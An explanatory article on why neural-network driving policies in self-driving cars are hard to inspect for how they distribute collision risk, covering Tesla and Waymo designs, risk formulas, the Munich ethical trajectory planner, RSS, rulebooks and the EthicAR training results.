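# Why learned driving policies are hard to inspect for their ethics

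## How a car's driving policy handles risk, and what makes it opaque

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Waymo, now the leading robotaxi company, began as a Google project in 2009, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts its total at 200 million driverless miles. A car's driving policy is the function that turns what the car senses into a planned path or a control command. Engineers wrote much of the policy by hand in early systems, but recent systems rely mostly on a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, engineers fit to recorded driving or to scores earned in simulation.

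Any driving policy, written or learned, distributes risk among the people on a street, because a car that leaves more room on one side leaves less on the other. With a written policy, an outsider could in principle read the passage that determines how it does this. A learned policy has no such passage, so even the engineers who built it have to find out by other means.

### Four jobs and three designs

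Driving software has four tasks. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead and a van parked on the right. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next, such as the cyclist swinging out around the van. Planning picks a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point, and control turns the trajectory into steering angles and braking. Most of the ethical choices occur in planning, but a system can't account for risk to a person it fails to detect.

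Developers have organised these jobs in three ways. In a rule-based system, people write out the conditions. The Japanese technology outlet @IT (2026) gives the standard example, an instruction to brake when the light ahead is red, and the standard complaint that nobody can write enough instructions to cover every street. In a modular learned system, each job has its own trained network, and the networks pass on results that a person can read, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole, without boundaries between the jobs, to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands.

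Tesla is the clearest end-to-end case. Elluswamy (2026), who heads its AI team, described in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* a single network that takes in video from eight cameras, sound, navigation instructions and the car's speed, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. According to @IT, Elon Musk has said that the company replaced 300,000 lines of hand-written code in 2023 with a network trained on millions of video clips. Axios lists Wayve and Waabi as end-to-end developers too.

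@IT wrote in June 2026 that Waymo did not use the end-to-end approach, but Waymo's own account is different. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three components. A fast one fuses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), a slower one trained using Google's Gemini model interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire, and a decoder uses both outputs to generate trajectories. Training signals run back through the whole model. Tsui's conference slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show the same layout. Unlike a bare end-to-end network, Waymo's system also outputs readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layout, and has a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory.

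Part of the disagreement is over terminology. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who uses "end-to-end" to describe how a network is trained, regardless of how many parts it has. By that definition, Tesla and Waymo both train end to end. Waymo still maintains that the two approaches differ. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in August 2026 that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since the standards Waymo wants would, as Axios notes, favour the firm with the longest head start.

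Waymo's intermediate results reveal part of how a car treats risk, because an engineer can use them to check whether the system registered a pedestrian. But Waymo also trains the step that determines how much space the car then leaves the pedestrian, and its post gives no criteria for the check that comes after that step.

### Why an uneventful drive is an ethical matter

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, counted for each person exposed. If several collisions are possible, person i carries the sum

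Rᵢ = Σ p(c) · h(i, c)

where p(c) is the probability of collision c and h(i, c) is the harm that c would do to that person. Regulators use the word more loosely. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), UN and EU rules rest on the "absence of unreasonable risk" and mostly mean harm to life and limb, while a German ordinance wavers between that standard and no risk at all. A limit on unreasonable risk leaves open who should carry the reasonable remainder.

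Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left. In this invented example, a car in the middle of the gap collides with the cyclist in 3 passes per million and with the lorry in 1. Thirty centimetres further left, it collides with the cyclist in 1 pass per million and with the lorry in 4. On a scale where death is 1, the harm to a struck cyclist is 0.5, the harm to the car's passenger in a collision with the lorry is 0.2, and nobody else is harmed. Multiplying the chance of each collision by its harm gives a risk in the middle of 1.5 per million for the cyclist and 0.2 for the passenger, a total of 1.7. Further left, the cyclist's risk is 0.5 and the passenger's is 0.8, a total of 1.3.

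A policy that minimises collisions keeps the car in the middle (4 per million against 5), while a policy that minimises total harm moves it left. Moving left raises the passenger's own risk fourfold, and the passenger might reasonably ask who agreed to that. Somebody has to decide whether to minimise total harm, the largest individual share of it, or something else, because the arithmetic can't settle that choice.

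Speed works in much the same way. If two cars start braking equally hard at the same spot, one from 40 km/h and the other from 50, the faster car is still doing 30 km/h at the point where the slower one stops. This is because equal braking over an equal distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, and 50² − 40² = 30². On a hundred-metre street, the extra speed saves the passenger 1.8 seconds but increases the risk to anyone who steps off the kerb in front of the car.

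Most public discussion has focused on the trolley problem rather than on how cars handle risk. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that this focus obscures how the technology works. She expected self-driving cars to run on something like a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. The car cannot fully observe the state of the world, because its sensors have a limited range and other vehicles block the view. Its software therefore uses past observations and actions to maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states. A policy maps each belief to an action. The action changes the state and brings a positive or negative reward, and then the cycle repeats. The optimal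 policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards given less weight.

Very little of the trolley story fits this, because the bystander makes one choice and knows what will happen, while the car makes many small choices on incomplete information. A learning system also wouldn't produce the right answer to a dilemma on its own. Engineers would have to train it on such cases hundreds or thousands of times, and they would first have to specify which outcome counts as right, which philosophers can't agree on. Roff concludes that a car is not a moral agent and that people should question the engineers about the objectives they set and how they trade one against another.

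Roff's POMDP forecast still describes the problem well, but it describes the software less well. Elluswamy does not mention an explicit belief state. Tesla's network needs some history, such as thirty seconds of video, to account for things like who reached a stop sign first. If anything serves as Roff's belief state, it is whatever the network computes from that history, in a format nobody specified.

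Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends trolley cases because they isolate single assumptions, such as whether numbers matter. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, thinks that many critics misunderstand the method, and uses it to argue that even someone who would divert the trolley has good reason to want automated cars not to swerve. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, uses physics to reach a similar conclusion. He argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car can know in such a moment.

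If Davnall is right, the last half-second is fairly easy to explain, but the seconds before it, when the car settled on its speed and lane position, still need explaining. Any single pass between the cyclist and the lorry will almost certainly harm no one. Over a million passes there will be four or five collisions, and the lane position determines how many involve a cyclist and how many involve a lorry. This is the statistical trolley problem, which keeps the question of who should bear the harm but drops the certainty and the single dramatic choice that Roff objected to. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) pairs the trolley with the bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Nobody who fits a bull bar has chosen a victim, but across a whole country's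 traffic it moves injuries from one group of people to another. A driving policy can do the same by shifting the car's lane position by thirty centimetres.

### How a network learns to drive

Imitation is the simpler of the two main training methods. Engineers collect recordings in which each moment pairs what the sensors picked up with what a human driver did. They feed the sensor data to the network, which at first puts out nonsense. A loss function then measures how far each output lies from the human's action. In a basic version,

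L = (1/N) · Σ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

where aᵢ is what the human did in example i, âᵢ is what the network put out, and N is the number of examples. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and the training program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. Then it does this again, over millions of clips.

That formula has no term for harm. If the human driver left a cyclist 1.2 metres of space, outputs of 0.7 and 1.7 metres get the same penalty, 0.25, though only the first might lead to serious injury. Training encourages safety indirectly, because human drivers mostly avoid hitting people and a policy that copies them well will mostly avoid it too. Developers can add a penalty for collisions to the loss. This would at least put in writing how training treats harm, but it would not describe the resulting policy.

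Human judgment also enters through the choice of recordings. Elluswamy says that Tesla's fleet could supply 500 years of driving every day and that nearly all of it is boring, so the company looks for interesting moments, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, saw a bias in this source of data, because the drivers whom the software copies can afford an expensive car and drive in the countries where Tesla sells most. If those drivers pass cyclists closely, the policy will probably learn to do the same, even though no engineer decided that it should.

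Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a score instead of human examples. The policy drives in a simulator, a reward function gives points for each step, and the training program adjusts the weights so that actions which led to higher totals become more likely. Waymo trains its driving model partly in this way, with rewards and penalties in a simulated environment. The reward function can express harm as a number. Suppose it deducts 100 points for a collision and 0.1 for each second of delay. A policy that maximises expected points will then accept up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision to save one second, since 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. No responsible developer would use those figures, but any set of figures implies an exchange rate between delay and injury, which a reader could work out from the reward function.

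That rate is what the engineers asked for, but the finished policy may not stick to it on a given street. Training only pushes the policy toward high scores in the situations the simulator produced, and two policies with equal scores there can behave differently elsewhere. Roff similarly points out that exact solutions usually take too much computation, and that engineers lose any guarantee of optimal behaviour when they approximate. The score itself can also be hard to interpret. At Waymo, a learned model called the Critic evaluates the driving, so one trained network supplies part of the feedback for another.

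Training a driving policy produces a list of weights. Each weight has been adjusted slightly millions of times in response to unrelated scenes, and each contributes to the output in many kinds of scene. No single weight represents how much room to leave a cyclist. The network's units, the small elements that combine signals and pass them on, don't each have a single meaning either. The same unit may respond to brake lights, red shop signs and wet tarmac, because training favours whatever lowers the loss, whether or not the resulting units are easy to label.

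According to Understanding AI, programmers of older driving software chose what to record about each road user, such as vehicle type, speed, and whether a turn signal was on. A 2024 Waymo research system, which the outlet suspects is close to what the company's cars now use, represents each object as a string of numbers in a format determined by training. Some of the numbers probably distinguish a fire truck from a tree trunk, and others may reflect how a pedestrian holds their head. Anyone looking for where the system accounts for a pedestrian's vulnerability would have to start from those numbers, with no explanation of what each one means.

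### Probability, randomness and opacity

A system can be a neural network, be probabilistic, or be impossible to explain without having the other two properties. People often conflate the three when they call neural networks probabilistic and treat this as the reason nobody can explain them.

A network may output probabilities, such as 0.7 for "yield" and 0.3 for "proceed". If the software always chooses the more probable action, the same input gives the same action every time. If it samples from the distribution instead, the car's behaviour is random, and it would proceed in about three of ten identical situations. Randomness is different from opacity. A system is opaque when people with full access to it cannot say why it acts as it does. A network with fixed weights can be completely opaque without ever drawing a random number, and a rule such as "when two cars arrive together, yield with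 probability one half" is clear even though it is random.

A formula can include probabilities and still be easy to read. Teller and Lombrozo (2015), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, a patent granted to Google, describe a car that weighs the information it could gain from an action, such as moving to get a better view, against the risk of that action. In this patent family, the risk penalty for a bad event is its magnitude multiplied by its probability. Although every quantity is uncertain, a reader can see how the car weighs risk against information, object to the magnitude assigned to hitting a pedestrian, and calculate what a different magnitude would change. A planner built in Munich, which has its ethical principles written into the cost function, can be read in the same way. However, the probabilities may themselves come from a learned predictor,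 in which case a reader can see how the formula uses them but not how the predictor arrived at them.

Tesla's use of the word "deterministic" can mislead. When Elluswamy lists determinism among the strengths of an end-to-end network, he means that its latency, the time it takes to produce an action, is predictable. This matters a great deal in a moving car, but it doesn't help anyone explain why the car braked.

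Héder gives the fullest account of opacity, describing a system that is opaque even to the engineers who built it. He argues that it is so complex, changes itself so much through learning, and comes from so large a team that no single person can comprehend it, even though the software's details are "knowable down to the last bit". Opacity in this sense differs from secrecy, because a company could end the secrecy by publishing every weight and the system would still be opaque.

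Héder also describes sources of opacity that have nothing to do with neural networks. A grey car may hit more pedestrians than an otherwise identical yellow one because people notice it later. A hot processor slows down, so the car may perceive the same scene slightly less well on a warm day. A pedestrian may jump to exactly where the car is swerving. All of these contribute to what Héder calls the design-time knowledge gap. The designers of an autonomous car must settle everything in advance, for situations they can only partly foresee, whereas a human driver decides on the spot.

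The gap is real, but it includes more than opacity in the narrow sense. Designers failed to foresee an effect of the grey car but can explain it fully once they have looked into it, whereas they may observe a network's behaviour a thousand times and still be unable to explain it. Héder proposes testing systems together with people to find out which ones people feel they can predict. This addresses unforeseen effects better than unexplained behaviour, because a car that always passes cyclists too closely is very predictable even if nobody can explain why it does so.

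A faithful explanation would address the narrow problem by identifying what actually produced the action, rather than something that merely could have. Suppose a car slows beside a school and the system reports a child near the kerb. The child was there, and slowing was sensible. But if the car would have slowed just as much without the child, because of the brake lights ahead, the report is plausible but unfaithful. Elluswamy says engineers can attach probes to Tesla's network and read its reasoning traces to check whether the reasoning was consistent with the action. He also says this reasoning can be present in training and detached when the car drives. Consistency is a weaker test than faithfulness, since the report about the child would pass it. The same doubt applies to driving models that output a written reason alongside the trajectory.

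### Whether to call it ethical reasoning

Tesla vice president Ashok Elluswamy gives the example of a car with one written rule to stay out of the oncoming lane and another to avoid puddles. When the only way around a puddle is through the oncoming lane, the right choice depends on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the cameras can see clearly. Elluswamy calls this a tiny trolley problem and doubts that separate rules can settle it. He also claims, in a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, that a network trained on human driving picks up values "aligned with what humans value".

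The network learns from what people did. Drivers speed and pass too close, which most of them would not defend if asked, and a policy that copied them perfectly would do the same. Roff similarly warned in 2018 that data on people's moral choices shows what those people think, which may differ from what morality requires. Tesla can reduce the problem by picking good drivers or adding rewards, but then the values come from whoever chooses the drivers or rewards.

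Japanese law obliges drivers to protect pedestrians who are about to cross at a crossing, but doesn't specify what "about to cross" looks like. An end-to-end network can learn to stop there as a person would. @IT argues that the system nevertheless contains no legal reason, such as "because there is a duty to pedestrians", so there is nothing to show a court after an accident. The network probably doesn't contain the duty as a stated sentence, but it may still have an internal signal that tracks the pedestrian's danger and makes the car brake.

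Human drivers don't consciously go through traffic laws at crossings either. Héder, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, doesn't separate skill from knowledge and would call what the car has tacit knowledge, like a cyclist's knowledge of how to balance. But a human driver can usually say afterwards what they were worried about, and can accept that a worry was misplaced and drive differently the next day. If a policy reasons about risk, then at the least, the danger to a particular person must help produce its action, and changing that danger alone must change the action. An investigator can test whether this is true of a given network. Good driving doesn't establish it, because a policy could slow down near schools because of the signs and road markings and never respond to a child. Without such a test, we can say only that a learned policy has a pattern of treating risk.

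## A planner with its ethical principles written down

Two automotive engineers and an AI ethics researcher at the Technical University of Munich built a planner whose treatment of risk fits into a few lines of mathematics. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turns five ethical principles into formulas that a computer can evaluate many times a second. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023). Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), revises the main formula, reports a survey of people's views on the weights and gives fuller results.

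This planner is about as readable as a driving policy gets, so it is a good standard for judging how readable learned policies are. But some of what determines its choices isn't in the formulas.

### From candidate paths to a choice

Ten times a second, the planner generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by varying how far the car moves sideways and what speed it reaches. For each candidate, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected. It then sorts the candidates into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a ceiling on acceptable risk, and valid. It keeps only the candidates at the best available level and scores them with a cost function. The car follows the one with the lowest score until the next round.

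Risk is again collision probability times harm. To calculate the probability, the planner first uses a neural network, Wale-Net, to predict where other vehicles will go. The network's inputs are up to two seconds of a vehicle's past positions, the positions of its neighbours and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it outputs an expected position and a measure of how uncertain that position is. Together these describe a bell-shaped distribution of possible positions (a two-dimensional normal distribution). The planner then calculates the collision probability by adding up the part of this distribution that overlaps with the space its own car would occupy at that moment.

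Harm starts with physics. In a collision between road users A and B, the speed of A changes by

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,600 kg car at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist at 5 metres per second, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by only 0.3, so the formula accounts for much of the cyclist's vulnerability through mass alone.

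A second formula converts the speed change into harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and his colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash reports, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. H is the probability of an injury of grade 3 or higher on a standard medical scale, and c_area depends on which side of the vehicle is hit. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) lists coefficients for this formula. With those values, a crash that changes a car's speed by 50 km/h has a harm of about 0.15 if the car is hit from the side and 0.08 if it is hit from the rear. The model leaves out property damage and people's age and gender.

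Risk varies along a trajectory, so the planner takes the highest value within the two seconds as that person's risk, Rᵢ.

### The principles as formulas

For a valid trajectory, the planner adds up costs for risk, mobility and comfort. In the dissertation's version, the risk part is

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B / n)·J_R

where n is the number of road users and each w is a weight that somebody has to choose.

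The Bayes term is the average risk, J_B = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ. Minimising it minimises total risk, which is the utilitarian position. The term doesn't depend on who carries the risk, so a planner minimising only this term would expose one person to a large risk if that reduced the combined risk to everyone else by slightly more.

The equality term, J_E, is the average difference |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users. Used alone, it can lead to absurd choices. In one of Geisslinger's examples, it favours an option that is certain to cause two people maximum harm over one with a one-in-ten chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first leaves both equally badly off.

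The maximin term, J_M = (max Hᵢ)^γ, is based on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to whoever is worst off. Harms are much larger numbers than risks, which are harms multiplied by a small probability. The exponent γ, which Geisslinger determined by experiment, shrinks the harms to a similar size.

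The responsibility term is J_R = Σ rᵢ·Rᵢ, where rᵢ runs from 0 to just under 1. The planner subtracts this term, so the risk to a person counts for less if that person is responsible for the dangerous situation. To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking the laws of physics or traffic. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's legal area, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. Motor vehicles also get a small amount of responsibility whatever they do, because their mass makes traffic more dangerous. Geisslinger and his colleagues leave to later research how much responsibility each kind of violation should carry.

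This term also shows that a reader can find a mistake in a written formula by hand, and a programmer can fix it in one line. The 2022 version gives the term the weight w_B but doesn't divide by n. As written, with three road users, anyone whose responsibility exceeded one third would have counted negatively in the Bayes and responsibility terms combined, so those terms would have favored trajectories that endangered them. The dissertation discusses this danger and adds the division, which keeps every person's contribution above zero.

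The planner applies the ceiling, R_max, separately from the sum of the four terms. It rejects every trajectory whose risk exceeds the ceiling, as long as at least one other trajectory stays below it. If none does, the planner drops speed and comfort from the calculation and minimises the risk cost alone. Geisslinger illustrates the ceiling's effect with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks coming the other way. Without a ceiling, the car overtakes because the penalty for driving slowly outweighs the added risk. The planner has no rule about overtaking scooters, but with a ceiling of one in ten million, the car stays behind.

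### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car approaching a cyclist can either keep its lane and pass close or swing out towards oncoming traffic. The figures in this example are invented, and each group counts as one road user.

| | Keeping the lane (p × H) | Swinging out (p × H) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.00160 | 0.0005 × 0.8 = 0.00040 |
| Oncoming occupants | 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002 | 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.00060 |
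| Own passengers | 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 | 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.00060 |
| Total risk | 0.00163 | 0.00160 |

A selfish planner considers only the risk to its own passengers. Swinging out would multiply that risk by 60, so the planner keeps its lane and leaves the cyclist with 98% of the total risk. The Bayes term favours swinging out only slightly, because the two options' total risks differ by less than 2%.

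The equality term is much more decisive. It strongly favours swinging out, because the average difference between two road users is 0.00106 in the lane and 0.00013 further out. Oddly, maximin, the principle meant to protect the worst-off person, doesn't favour either option. A struck cyclist would suffer a harm of 0.8 either way, and the maximin term doesn't take into account that swinging out makes the collision four times less likely.

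Suppose the cyclist has broken a traffic rule. With only the Bayes and responsibility terms, a responsibility value r of just 0.03 makes the car keep its lane. If the equality term counts as much as the Bayes term, the car swings out for every permitted value of r. With the weights from Geisslinger's survey (0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin), the car keeps its lane once r reaches about 0.55. So how much protection a cyclist loses by making a mistake depends heavily on a weight that seems unrelated to responsibility.

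A ceiling of 0.001 would rule out keeping the lane before the planner considered any costs. The real planner would consider more than two candidates, and staying behind the cyclist would often be better than both.

### What happened in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and his colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 2,000 scenarios from a public collection called CommonRoad. The scenarios include city streets, country roads and motorways in Europe, the United States and China. Some come from recorded traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. The other road users follow fixed scripts and don't react to the car. The researchers therefore left out the responsibility term, since it makes little sense to hold road users responsible for failing to brake when they can't react.

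The 2022 paper compared three planners: an ethical one that gave the Bayes, equality and maximin terms equal weight, a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one with no risk term. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, while risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the ethical one.

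In the dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also ran the planner with each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all simulated crashes. The dissertation gives figures for everyone outside the car and for the pedestrians and cyclists within that group, so the column for other motorists is the first figure minus the second.

| Planner | Own car | Other motorists | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
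|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical mix | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical mix cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%. Harm to the car's own occupants rose by 0.51 and harm to other motorists rose by 1.07, so most of the added harm fell on people who had neither bought the car nor chosen its weights. One can defend this, since they too are driving heavy machines, but it doesn't quite fit Geisslinger's description of the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to the automated car.

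The totals barely differ, at 15.21 and 15.54. A single crash could account for the gap, and the 2022 paper warns that the simulation produced few accidents. The planner without a risk term did nearly twice as much harm as either of these, so most of the benefit seems to come from taking risk into account at all, even selfishly.

Maximin did badly on its own, causing almost as much harm as the planner with no risk term and more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner. A planner that puts avoiding the worst conceivable injury above all else will accept many injuries that are more likely. When maximin is combined with the other principles, its effect is small enough that the combined result stays close to the Bayes result.

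Adding a ceiling of one in 100,000 to the ethical mix reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but lowering the ceiling to one in a million raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to scripted traffic driving into a very cautious car when it slows down or stops. On a real road, most drivers would brake.

The absolute figures shouldn't be applied to real streets, because many of the scenarios are close to unsolvable. The winning programs in the 2023 CommonRoad competition solved between 36% and 50% of them. IEAI, the university's ethics institute and a partner in the project, summarises the finding as the selfish algorithm putting road users such as cyclists at higher risk, but the published numbers combine cyclists with pedestrians, so they don't show the risk to cyclists alone.

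### How far the formula can be read

Anyone can try other weights, because the software is public. TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* repository includes settings for the ethical, selfish and standard planners, and running one through all the scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. Access to the code matters because watching the car would reveal very little about which planner it uses. Geisslinger compared trajectories from the different planners and found that the differences are hardly noticeable in a single scenario.

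The collision probabilities are harder to inspect because they come from a neural network, Wale-Net. In the cyclist example, the Bayes term favours swinging out when the probability of hitting the cyclist from the lane is 0.0020. If the network had estimated 0.0019, the total for keeping the lane would be 0.00155, and the term would favour keeping the lane instead.

Geisslinger lists further weaknesses in these probabilities. The bell-shaped distributions extend past the edge of the road, where vehicles can't go. This leaves less probability for the places they can go, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. The estimates also cover only uncertainty about where others will move, not about what the sensors have detected.

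The harm model is a readable formula, but its coefficients reflect biases in the data behind them. In the American crash reports, a hit on the driver's side looked worse than the same hit on the other side because there is always someone in the driver's seat. The researchers noticed this and made the model symmetrical. Other distortions of this kind may remain, and finding them requires knowing how the crash data was collected.

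The formula doesn't contain the reasons for its weights either. The survey weights come from an online experiment in which people chose nine times between two ways of dividing risk between two strangers. Geisslinger fitted the weights to their answers. Of the 247 people whose answers he used, 80% were men, most were German, and the largest age group was people in their twenties. He acknowledges that they don't represent the public and that an average of divided opinions is a compromise, not a consensus. Their answers gave maximin about a third of the weight, and the questions included no information about how it would perform in traffic.

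The survey also didn't ask how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. That depends on the balance between the total risk cost and the cost of driving below the target speed, which Geisslinger set by experiment while building the standard planner and kept fixed throughout. This balance probably affects a pedestrian's safety at least as much as the split between Bayes and equality does. The ceiling also needs a numerical value, which ethics alone doesn't determine. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), a follow-up from the same project, tries to find one by comparing automated cars with other means of transport.

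### Safe distances and ranked rules

Other written schemes avoid adding up risks. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye, who proposed it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It defines the distances a car must keep so that it won't be to blame for a collision. For a car following another, the minimum is

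d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes the worst plausible case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can (b_max) while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at no less than b_min. Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car must then keep 40 metres back. If the front car can brake at only 6, the distance falls to 32 metres.

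Anyone can check whether a car kept this distance, without predicting probabilities. But RSS doesn't distribute risk, so if both ways of passing the cyclist satisfy the required distances, it has no basis for choosing between them. Geisslinger also cites early findings that a car relying only on rules about responsibility may put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents. RSS does require the car to avoid a collision when it can do so without causing another, so this criticism applies more to the general approach than to every detail of RSS.

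Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks, which rank driving rules by priority, in the 2019 paper *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule scores how badly a trajectory violates it, and the ranking may leave some pairs of rules unordered. When the ranking is complete, the planner compares trajectories on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Li and Okhrin describe a related planner that ranks road users instead of rules and reduces the risk to each in descending order.

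Designers who rank their rules don't have to say how many units of one thing are worth a unit of another. In the cyclist example, the car swings out if the cyclist's risk is ranked first and keeps its lane if the passengers' risk is. But the top rule decides the outcome however small the difference. With the cyclist's risk first, reducing it by one in a billion would justify any increase in the passengers' risk. Designers could add a threshold below which differences don't count, but they would then have to justify a number again.

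### The same formula as a training cost

Li and Okhrin, at the Technical University of Dresden, took the Bayes, equality and maximin terms from the planner and used them to train a neural network. They argue that written planners need careful tuning and depend on policies fixed in advance, whereas a network can learn from varied traffic. Their system, EthicAR, uses the formula only during training, where it helps determine which behaviour the training program reinforces.

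The network receives the car's speed and position on the road, two waypoints ahead, and the relative positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. It outputs a target sideways position, a target speed and the time to reach them. Conventional software then draws a smooth path and steers along it.

Training uses a reward for ordinary driving and a separate cost for risk. The reward favours progress and a suitable speed, and gives 25 points for arriving. It deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 15 for leaving the road. These figures are as easy to read as the Munich weights, and as easy to object to, since running over a pedestrian costs exactly as much as driving off the road. The ethical cost comes on top:

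J = 3.33·J_B + 3.33·J_E + 3.33·J_M

For comparison, Li and Okhrin trained selfish versions whose cost counts only the risk to the car itself, with a weight of 10.

The network must maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit, which the researchers set at 0.6, 0.75 or 1.0. The training program enforces the limit by applying a penalty to each unit of cost. It raises the penalty while the network exceeds the limit and lowers it when the network stays below. The final trade-off between progress and risk emerges from this adjustment, so nobody writes it down.

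Dangerous moments are rare, so the cost is close to zero at most steps, which gives the network little to learn from. EthicAR therefore stores past experiences and replays the most informative ones more often, including those where its cost estimate was wrong. It also keeps a memory of recent time steps, which helps it predict how other road users will move. To test what each feature contributes, Li and Okhrin trained one version without the prioritised replay and another without the memory. They trained each network for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public recordings of real traffic, then tested all of them on 75 scenarios not used in training.

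The next table gives the average risk to other road users in those tests. The first number in each cell is for the selfish version and the second for the ethical one.

| Network | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EthicAR | 0.099 / 0.071 | 0.157 / 0.088 | 0.119 / 0.099 |
| Without prioritised replay | 0.154 / 0.165 | 0.128 / 0.139 | 0.176 / 0.134 |
| Without memory | 0.158 / 0.213 | 0.137 / 0.145 | 0.129 / 0.166 |

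A network with no risk cost at all scored 0.398, and every version in the table improved on that. In the full EthicAR, the ethical version was safer for others at all three limits, as its designers intended. But in five of the six comparisons for the reduced networks, the version trained on the ethical cost put other people at more risk than the selfish version did. Several of these gaps are small, and the spread within each result is about as large as the average, so some of them may be noise. At the strictest limit, however, the same formula, with the same weights and training scenarios, led to a risk of 0.071 in one network and 0.213 in another, a difference that someone who read only the formula would not have expected.

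Learning curves from training show the same problem. With the cost limit at 1.0, all the networks ended up with similar rewards, but only the full EthicAR stayed within the limit.

At limits of 0.6 and 0.75, the ethical version of EthicAR put its own passengers at less risk than the selfish version did (0.029 against 0.041, and 0.031 against 0.044). Li and Okhrin take this as a sign that consideration for others also protects the car. That may be right, since a car that keeps its distance from others is harder to hit. But the selfish network was penalised only for its own risk, yet it did worse on that measure than a network penalised for everyone's, so it can't have learned to minimise its own risk very well. At the limit of 1.0 the order reversed, with 0.025 for the selfish version and 0.031 for the ethical one. In the Munich simulations, where the planner evaluates its formula directly,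 the selfish planner did the least harm to its own car, as one would expect.

In one test scenario, which resembles the invented example, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The network without a risk cost overtakes with an uncomfortably small gap, and both reduced networks attempt something similar. The full EthicAR stays behind the cyclist and keeps the highest risk to others at about 0.1. Li and Okhrin call this ethically aligned behaviour, and a considerate driver would do the same. But this is one of four scenarios they chose to discuss, and it doesn't show what the network would do on a wider road or behind a faster cyclist.

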